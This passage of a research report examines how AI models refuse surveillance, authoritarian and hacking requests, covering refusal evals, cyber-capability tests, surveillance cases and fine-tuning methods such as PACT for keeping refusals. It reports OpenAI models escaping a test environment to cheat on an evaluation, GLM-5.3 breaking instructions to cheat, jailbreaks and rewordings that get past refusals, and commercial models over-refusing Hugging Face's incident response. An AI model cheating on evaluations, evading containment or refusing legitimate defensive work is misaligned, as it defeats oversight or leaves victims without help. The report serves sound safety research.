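Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* measures how models respond to requests that would help someone gain or abuse political power. Its 138 scenarios include mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of a company's critics. In March 2026, Hall gave them to five models at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the request is plain. Higher levels use euphemisms, spread the request over several turns or place it in a document. At the highest level, the model gets an innocent-sounding programming task in a codebase that is clearly for an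 authoritarian project. Language models scored the answers out of 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the plain requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five complied with the programming tasks almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that would identify protest organisers by their faces, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude responded to the Iranian units in much the same way.

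This result matters for coding agents such as Composer 2 because many of the requests they receive resemble the tasks in Hall's hardest level. Hall did not test Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's starting model. If Kimi K2.5 also complied with nearly all such tasks, there were few refusals of this kind for Cursor's training to weaken.

Hall doesn't assume a model should always refuse. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from an ordinary public administration or a repressive one, and the model may have no way to tell which. Because the eval scores only resistance, a model that refused everything open to misuse would do very well on it, even though it would be useless for most work in institutions.

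Free Systems, Hall's research group, reported when Claude Opus 4.8 came out that Anthropic had since used the eval to train and test its own models. Hall wants new scenarios kept secret so that models can't score well by training on them. A later leaderboard used 103 held-out scenarios, and *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, copied its scores for 20 models in July 2026. Among Chinese models, Kimi K3 resisted 90.3% of the scenarios, close to the leaderboard's highest score of 91.3%. GLM 5.2 resisted 46.6%, Qwen 3.7 Plus 45.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7%. If these figures are right, a company's choice of Chinese starting model could make a large difference to how often the model resists, even before the company trains it further.

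The figures need some caution because the blog gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick an overall score of 0% but also says that the model refused every direct request, and these can't both be true.

### Ninety-six requests in three languages

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Hall's eval into 96 requests, 12 in each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, the surveillance state, suppression of opposition, personality cults, erosion of democracy and ethnic persecution. The requests are in English, and translators also put them into Chinese and French. The study covers ten models: four American, four Chinese, and two small open-weight ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

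The researchers do not break down refusal rates by category, so there is no separate figure for surveillance. They report the eight larger models' refusal rates on 58 of the 96 requests in English and on 58 other harmful requests of similar severity, such as requests for help with hacking or harassment.

| Model | Developer's country | Authoritarian requests refused | Other harmful requests refused |
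|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | China | 97% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | China | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | US | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 21% | 84% |

On average, the Chinese models refused 88.8% of the authoritarian requests and the American ones 64.7%. They also refused slightly more of the other requests, 100% against 94.3%. To see whether the difference was specific to politics, Liu and colleagues subtracted one gap from the other:

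(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 points.

With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese, and about a quarter of them give a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference is −0.9 points. The table is therefore poor evidence that Chinese models in general refuse more of these requests.

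DeepSeek refused 79% of the surveillance requests in Liu and colleagues' test, but in Hall's test a DeepSeek model complied with nearly 80% of the direct requests. The two studies used different prompts and scoring rules, and perhaps different versions of the model. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals. A company that runs an open model itself without that filter may therefore see fewer refusals than the table suggests, and neither study's figure is a safe estimate for a downloaded copy.

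Another experiment in the study suggests that some of these refusals may have little to do with protecting people from surveillance. The researchers wrote 216 lawful, peaceful requests from an ordinary citizen, such as help with an essay opposing a government's data-collection programme. They changed only the place names and the government, making the same request about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than those about a foreign democracy. American models also refused requests about China more often.

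A Chinese model might refuse to help monitor protesters in Wuhan partly because the request is about protest in China. If so, a company that trains away the model's political censorship could remove that refusal too. This is a guess, because the experiment used requests from citizens, not security agencies. A company could check by asking the model to help monitor protesters in Wuhan and in Lyon, before and after its training.

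Counting refusals only in English can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the citizens' requests in Chinese, the Chinese models gave hedged or partial answers 22% of the time, compared with 2.2% in English. Rewording also got past many refusals. On a separate set of 144 political requests, an automated search for other wordings got the Chinese models to answer 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. The figure was 40.7% for the American models, ranging from 8.3% for Claude to 81.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers call these rewording results preliminary.

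Liu and colleagues say their design can't show whether Chinese regulation caused any difference between the countries, because developers also differ in data, architecture and training. Language models did most of the labelling, but people who checked 480 answers agreed with them closely.

### A before-and-after test

None of these results shows how a company's further training changes a model's refusals of surveillance requests. A search found no published tests that compare an adapted model with its starting model on such requests, including any that compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) includes surveillance among its 585 prompts, which cover 34 countries, and reports that open-weight models are highly vulnerable to harmful political requests. An evaluator could give those prompts to both versions of a model, but would also need legitimate requests for comparison.

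A better test would start from about 200 ordinary tasks, such as joining two tables of phone records, searching a set of faces or summarising a person's posts. The evaluator would write a legitimate and an abusive version of each task, with as few differences as possible. For example, the phone records might belong to a kidnapping suspect named in a warrant in the legitimate version, and to everyone who attended a protest in the abusive one. Other pairs would change only the purpose, or only the legal authority. Half the tasks should be plain requests and half changes to existing code, with the purpose visible in the files.

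After running both models as in the paired test described earlier, the evaluator could calculate how well each one distinguishes the two versions:

*S* = (share of abusive versions refused) − (share of legitimate versions refused).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting model refuses 70% of the abusive versions and 20% of the legitimate ones, so *S* is 50 points. After one company's training, the model refuses 55% and 5%. *S* is still 50 points, so the model distinguishes the two equally well, but it has become more willing to help with both. After another company's training, the model refuses 40% and 15%, which halves *S* to 25 points and means the model has become worse at telling abuse from legitimate work. Readers need the two refusal rates as well as *S*, because *S* alone doesn't show that the first company's model also helps with more abuse than before.

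A test this size would be much more informative than the 12 surveillance prompts in the set of 96. The 15-point drop in refusals worked through earlier had a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 prompts. With 12 prompts, a similar drop would have a margin of about 26 points.

For Composer 2, which runs only inside Cursor's product, the evaluator would have to give Kimi K2.5 tools and instructions as close to Cursor's as possible. The code tasks should range from subtle to blatant surveillance, because if Kimi helps with all of them before further training, the test can't detect a loss of refusals.

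### Chinese research on policing and public security

Evidence about actual use comes mainly from research papers and companies' reports on banned accounts. In July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of dozens of Chinese papers. It finds that researchers are using distillation to build models for surveillance and other public-security work.

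Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher can be a closed model, because researchers need its outputs but not its weights. When someone fine-tunes an existing open-weight model as the student, it starts with its own refusals, and whether it keeps them depends partly on the teacher's answers. Cheung warns that distilled models may not retain the teacher's safeguards. That is plausible, especially if the researchers collect only helpful answers, but the review includes no refusal rates for the policing models.

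Most of the public-security work in the review appears to distil Chinese models. Engineers at a smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank large security models to run on processors inside street cameras, where they could pick out faces in poorly lit crowds. Refusals probably matter little here, because a model that only matches faces doesn't take requests in words.

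The review also says that another of the group's institutes built tools for intelligence collection, malware detection and tracing cyberattacks. Judging by its title, the paper it cites for this is a survey of how people use language models in threat analysis, so it is weak evidence that the institute built anything. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content. The review does not report that anyone has used it for either purpose.

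Cheung notes that Chinese papers often appear one or two years after the work is done, and argues that published research shows only the minimum of what China can do. That may be right, but the unpublished work could equally include many failed projects, and a paper about a camera model doesn't show that a city has installed it.

### A monitoring system on local models

According to Anthropic's report, a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and program Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, which had been deployed, covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption.

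One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. It originally required a warrant, but the operator asked to have that requirement removed. The finished component had the requirement off by default and kept data indefinitely. Unlike the detective in the earlier example, who claims to have a warrant, this operator asked for a system that wouldn't need one. A model can recognise such a request as a warning sign without verifying any document.

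Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. The ban did not stop the platform, Lakana 360, because it ran entirely on the customer's premises with local models. The case shows that a supplier can't switch off a surveillance system that runs on downloaded models. It isn't an example of further training weakening refusals, because Anthropic does not name the models or say whether anyone had trained them further or removed their refusals.

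The evidence for these cases differs in strength:

| Case | Furthest stage documented | Models | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in street cameras | Research paper | Distilled from larger security models | Use by any city |
| Social media classifier | Research paper proposing the use | Distilled from Claude | Use by anyone |
| Commercial platform profiling people in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot | Claude, as a hosted service | Later stages used against real targets |
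| Lakana 360 | Deployment, by Anthropic's account | Claude for engineering, unnamed local models in operation | Further training of the local models, or arrests based on the dossiers |

It is reasonable to worry about harm to particular people in Mali, but that harm is an inference. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic cites that record but does not connect any detention to Lakana 360.

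*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes an October commentary on Anthropic's report by researchers at Citizen Lab, a group that studies digital surveillance. They stressed that the report reflects what one company could detect over a short period, and that some of its attributions are uncertain. A company that sells only hosted models sees little of what people do with downloaded ones, so the report can't show how common systems like Lakana 360 are.

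The Citizen Lab researchers recommend that AI companies look for combinations of tasks that suggest surveillance, such as social media monitoring together with geolocation and guesses about people's politics, instead of relying on obvious keywords. A company that hosts the model can do this because it can see many requests from the same account. When an intelligence service runs the model on its own machines, only the service can see the requests.

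The model's own refusals are then the only obstacle that the service doesn't control from the start, and they may be a weak one. To write a dossier, a local model only has to summarise a phone number's records, and its instructions can describe the work as lawful. If an ordinary chat model would do that without objecting, the developers of Lakana 360 didn't need to weaken its refusals.

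## Requests to help with hacking and cyber defence

A request about hacking often reveals much less about its purpose than a security agency's request for a ranked list of its critics, because attackers and defenders do a lot of the same work. Both search software for flaws and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never intended. A defender may write the same exploit that an attacker would use to break in, either to find out whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix immediately or to check that a patch works.

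### What the text leaves out

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example of such a request. The model receives the patch for a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with a version of V8 that still has the flaw. It has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Chrome's own engineers might ask for this, but a criminal who knows that many people haven't installed the patch yet could send the same files with the same words.

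Users can say they are authorised to test a server, but a model can't check that. Some details look suspicious, such as an instruction to avoid setting off alarms, but companies pay professional testers to do this to learn whether the alarms work. A model that accepts every explanation will help any attacker who is willing to lie, but refusing whenever the material looks dangerous will block many defenders.

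Anthropic calls cybersecurity a particularly challenging area for safeguards because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves harmless and harmful ends. It wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models, but the same scan would be just as useful to someone who had stolen that code.

As with surveillance, a company that hosts a model can consider more than the text of a request, and might ask for proof that the customer owns the network. However, an attacker and a defender who send the same prompt to a downloaded model can expect the same help.

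### The Hugging Face response

In July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring detected an intruder in its internal systems. A malicious dataset had run code on one of the company's servers, and the intruder had then collected credentials and moved through several clusters of machines over a weekend (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken in to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

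Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the intruder's entire log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but the requests had to include large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

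The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, so the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. The team finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days.

This is a clear and harmful case of over-refusal. The customer was the victim of the attack, the work was legitimate, and the refusals came during an emergency. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".

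GLM-5.2 had no better way to tell an investigator from an intruder, though, and it might well have helped the intruder too.

The case is also weak evidence about open models in general. Hugging Face changed the model, the filters and the host together. If the providers' filters blocked the requests, the commercial models might have analysed the logs with the filters off. Open models also refuse some requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b answered only 3% of the military questions in EdgeRunner's test, and it might have refused to analyse attack logs as well. Hugging Face reports trying only one open model, and it did not publish a count of blocked requests or a check of GLM-5.2's accuracy. Its business depends on open models, but it said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

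David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew a broader conclusion, arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Government tests weaken his argument, because the best American models were far better than Chinese ones at cyberattacks. Sherman (2026) argues more narrowly, in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had already tried. That is a fair point, but the company might still have found an American open-weight model that could do the job.

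### How much GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refuse

Further training can weaken refusals only in a model that already refuses some requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured GLM-5.2's refusals in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them without extra filters, as a company adapting the model might.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with two kinds of request. The first was 30 questions on topics such as sabotage and evading defences, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). The second was ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model works as an agent for up to 300 messages. GLM-5.2 never refused these.

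The nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same test on it. CAISI did record refusals from GLM-5.2, probably because its requests were framed differently. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse users who say they mean harm, but to help with much the same work when users give no motive.

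These refusals would stop an attacker careless enough to state a motive, but not one who leaves it out. Never refusing exploit tasks isn't necessarily a fault, since Chrome's engineers would want the model to attempt them. To judge whether GLM-5.2 refuses the right requests, an evaluator would need pairs of technical tasks that differ in authorisation or purpose, like the surveillance pairs described earlier.

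The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which defenders need to study malware. AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. If a model refuses a task 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse three times in a row less than 3% of the time.

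AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published in July and updated in August. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes give no refusal rate and no separate results for openly malicious requests, so Kimi K3 may refuse some requests that the test didn't cover.

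When CAISI compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and American models, it left the American providers' filters on and gave GLM-5.2 none, which is how people would normally use each model. The results are a fair guide to what a user would experience, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' own training. That question matters most to a company adapting a model, because the company receives only the weights.

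### How well they can attack

The joint assessment also measured ability. For this, the institutes turned off the American providers' filters so that refusals would not lower the scores.

ExploitBench awards credit for each stage of an attack on V8, from crashing it to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In CAISI's earlier test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

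The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack involves 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

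With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because no one was defending it and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That is a serious ability for a model that anyone can download, though it is well short of the best.

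AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. This lag gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can use comparable open ones. It is also a reason to keep some limits on the closed models, regardless of which requests Chinese models refuse.

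### Why added skill can matter more than lost refusals

The FAR.AI score introduced earlier multiplies a model's ability by its willingness. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scores 24.4% on ExploitBench, and the model refused none of the tasks CAISI checked, so its FAR.AI score is 0.244 × 1 = 0.244. Training it to refuse less would therefore not raise the score, but training that raised its ability to 54.4%, the figure Z.ai gives for its next model, would more than double the score to 0.544.

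In the earlier example, the model refused 95% of requests, so losing its refusals raised the score far more than extra skill did. For GLM-5.2, extra skill raised the score more, at least on exploit tasks.

The two kinds of change also reinforce each other. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and tested them on biochemical and cyber tasks. Dangerous capability increased more in the larger models. Refusals that work therefore withhold more capability from a company that starts from a very capable model.

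The same training run can therefore carry quite different risks. Training GLM-5.2 on a firm's ordinary support chats would remove few refusals of exploit work, because the model already refuses little of it, and would probably add little skill. Training it to find vulnerabilities could make it much more useful to an attacker without changing its refusals. A before-and-after test that counted only refusals would not detect that increase in risk.

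Openly malicious requests are the exception, and GLM-5.2 still refuses most of them. Further training on harmless data could weaken those refusals, as it has in other models, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on GLM-5.2.

### Models trained on security data

Security companies have an obvious reason to make open-weight models better at security tasks, and the few published results suggest that further training can do this. It is less clear from these results how the training changes what the models refuse.

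*CyberLLMInstruct* reports a loss of safety in all seven open models tested, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi 3 Mini to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and for every type of attack. But the attacks followed a checklist of security risks in applications built on language models, and a model can become easier to trick with hidden instructions without becoming more willing to write malware. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are also a poor guide to how a newer model like GLM-5.2 would respond.

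Cisco's security models also gained knowledge, but Cisco built them from a raw model, so they can't be used to test whether security training weakens refusals. To isolate the effect of the security data, Cisco would have to give a second copy of the raw model the same post-training without that data.

Neither project reports how often the starting and adapted models refuse illegitimate hacking requests, or how well each performs legitimate work, all of which a buyer would want to know. Knowledge tests aren't enough to measure performance, because a model may correctly describe an exploit but be unable to build one. Cisco has since released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Finding vulnerabilities takes nearly the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them.

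### Whether training on code teaches hacking

A company could make a model better at hacking without intending to or training it on security data. Finding a flaw requires a close understanding of someone else's code, and an exploit is a program, so reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, of the kind Cursor used for Composer 2, could make a model better at both finding flaws and exploiting them.

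The best evidence comes from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. According to its model card, it uses the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement comes from post-training. Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. The card also includes results for Kimi K3.

| Benchmark | Main skill tested | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
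|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| CyberGym | Finding vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

Z.ai's post-training raised coding and hacking scores, most of all for exploits. Outside tests support the overall result. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 did best on short, well-defined tasks. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model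 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Coding practice may not be the cause of GLM-5.3's hacking skill, however. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "built to code", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai evidently intended some of this skill, and its figures don't separate the effect of the cyber training from that of the coding tasks.

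Kimi K3's scores also suggest that coding skill isn't enough to do well on ExploitBench. The model matches GLM-5.3 on the two coding benchmarks in the table but scores 22 points lower on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's direct practice on cyber tasks could explain much of that gap, though the models differ in many other ways, including pretraining.

Cheating can inflate benchmark scores too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model violated instructions in some of Irregular's evaluations. Z.ai took precautions in its own tests, such as restricting internet access and, on CyberGym, removing the version history that might contain the fix. Given those precautions and the Japanese result, cheating is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

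Coding practice probably adds some hacking skill, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much. To measure this, researchers could train one copy of a model on coding tasks screened to exclude security work and another on the same number of cyber tasks, then test both copies and the original for exploit skill. Cursor could run a rougher version by comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5.

GLM-5.3 shows that hacking ability can increase greatly when only the post-training changes. Z.ai has far more money and expertise than most companies that adapt models, so few of them could repeat this today. Some original developers are trying to limit what others can build on, and Moonshot has cut hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Tencent has in Hy4.

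Because the change is so fast, reassuring results also go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that such models could "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any of the 41 exploits. But Kimi K3 is older than GLM-5.3 and weaker on this test, so its failures are weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do.

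### Vetted access for defenders

If a model can't tell from the text whether a user is a defender, its developer can check before giving them access. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models.

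Vetted access has a clear advantage over a more permissive public model. Defenders can use the strongest tools available, and the provider can still monitor what they do and cut off anyone who misuses them. It also addresses the problem Hugging Face ran into, provided that the company has joined the programme before an attack, since few companies have time to apply during one.

It would not have given Hugging Face everything that GLM-5.2 did, because the company would still have had to send its attack logs, with credentials in them, to another firm. Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts this with GLM-5.2, which neither its developer nor a regulator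 can withdraw from people who already have the weights.

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the customers of a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen report. This is a good objection to a programme that gives access only to large firms. A hospital may need the help more than a bank does, and is less likely to have a security department that can apply. However, the programme could meet this objection by admitting more defenders, without making the same tools available to attackers.

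Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues later got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models protected by Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, and on Anthropic's side they tested a whole protected service rather than a model alone. Still, their result suggests that refusals in the released weights were not a good substitute for controlling access.

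SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, argues that developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities at all, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue responds that attackers already have capable agents and defenders need the same tools. Both are probably right about the speed of attackers. Vetted access to the best closed models gives defenders a head start only while those models remain ahead of open-weight ones.

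A company that adapts an open model can also vet customers itself. If it trains the model to find vulnerabilities and keeps it on its own servers, it can require customers to prove that they own the systems they want to test, and it can limit the model's tools to those systems. A defender with especially sensitive logs could run a more general open model in-house to analyse them and use the company's service for other work.

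## How an adapting company can keep or restore refusals

Vetting customers controls who can use an adapted model, but it doesn't stop the model from losing refusals in training. A company that wants to keep them can choose its training data more carefully, change the training itself, or repair the finished model. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, mostly on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and on standard sets of harmful prompts. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. They use this term even when the "attack" is only a plain question.

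### Choosing the training data

A company can start by searching its training data for examples that might weaken refusals. A filter for harmful text would miss many of them. *DataShield* (2026) describes filters that use how the model processes each example, such as how closely its internal representation of the example resembles those of malicious examples. *GradShield* (2026) cites evidence that training on as few as 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets can make a model less safe, so removing a small number might help. But the riskiest examples may be the ones the company most needs, such as a bank's answers about fraud.

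The company can keep its own training examples and add others that teach refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that if about 5% of the training examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful requests.

Later results are less consistent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, mixed random examples from three public safety datasets into the training data for seven tasks. Some mixtures helped a lot, and others did nothing or made the model less safe. Examples that the model already refused taught it less than examples it would have answered, so the researchers rank each example *d* by how much it could teach. They first compute

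*R*(*d*) = average over layers of [cos(*h*(*d*), *C*ᵣ) − cos(*h*(*d*), *C*ₐ)],

where *h*(*d*) is the model's internal state at the end of the example, and *C*ᵣ and *C*ₐ are its average states after refusing and after answering harmful requests. The ranking is *R* for the safe answer minus *R* for the answer the model gives by itself. When safety examples equal to 1% of the task data were added at random, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate was 59.2%. With the same number of top-ranked examples, it was 13.7%.

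Zhang and colleagues also found that a tenfold higher learning rate usually improved accuracy on the task and made the loss of safety much worse. A company that picks its settings by accuracy alone could therefore choose the more damaging ones.

The usual side effect of adding safety examples is over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes this in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. When its developers added refusals without adding general data, general data fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the training mix, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring general data's share fixed most of the over-refusal, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of those requests.

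Harmless prompts that look harmful are especially useful. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers added one harmless prompt, worded like a jailbreak, for every harmful one, and an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. With the hardest harmful prompts in the mix, attack success on one benchmark rose only from 2.1% to 5.1%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found the best balance with equal numbers, 1,200 of each kind. Leaving out the stock apology also reduced false refusals at every dataset size Kim and Kim tried, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

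### PACT: holding on to a few words

A company can also change what the training rewards. PACT, a method from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, builds on the idea that refusal depends heavily on a few words. The researchers compare a chat model with its raw version on harmful prompts and give each token *v* the score

*d*(*v*) = average of [*p*(*v*) in the chat model − *p*(*v*) in the raw model],

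where *p*(*v*) is the probability of that token at each position in the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring tokens include "I", "cannot" and "provide". Making the top 50 more probable in the raw model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35%.

During training, PACT keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and minimises

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × average over positions of Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)).

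*L*(task) is the ordinary training loss. The sum covers only the 50 tokens. For each one, *p* is the probability given by the model in training, and *q* is the frozen model's probability, weighted by *d*(*v*). The penalty grows as *p* and *q* diverge, and *λ*, set to 3, determines how much the penalty counts.

If a training example contains a harmful answer, the start of that answer can make even the frozen model less likely to refuse. PACT therefore blends in what the frozen model would predict without the user's prompt. In one experiment, penalizing drift only on the weighted safety tokens, rather than on the whole vocabulary, cut attack success from 73% to 51.5%, and adding the blend cut it to 10.5%. A general penalty on drift, like the one Cursor used, may therefore protect refusals poorly.

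The main experiments used 5,000 training examples, of which 500 were openly harmful. The table gives attack success on HarmBench.

| Model and task | Attack success before training | After ordinary training | After PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
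| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, school maths | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

This is good evidence that PACT limits the damage from harmful examples. Adding 500 safe examples to a similar mix left Llama-3.1-8B's attack success at 84.5%, compared with 1% for PACT. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary company data. When the news data contained nothing harmful, ordinary training raised Qwen's attack success only from 7% to 8%, so there was almost no damage for PACT to limit. PACT brought attack success to 6% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

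Wang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. This gap is important because PACT left two of the Llama models refusing more than they had before training, and some of the extra refusals could be of legitimate requests. Training with PACT also took 1.6 times as long and used 1.8 times as much memory. The company needs the raw version of its starting model too, which not every developer releases.

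### RefusalGuard: protecting the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, from Asif and Amiri, works on the model's activations instead of its words. It freezes the downloaded weights and trains small modules that edit the activations as the model runs. If *h* is an activation before the edit and *h*′ is the same activation afterwards, the training minimises

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × average of ‖*P*(*h*′ − *h*)‖²,

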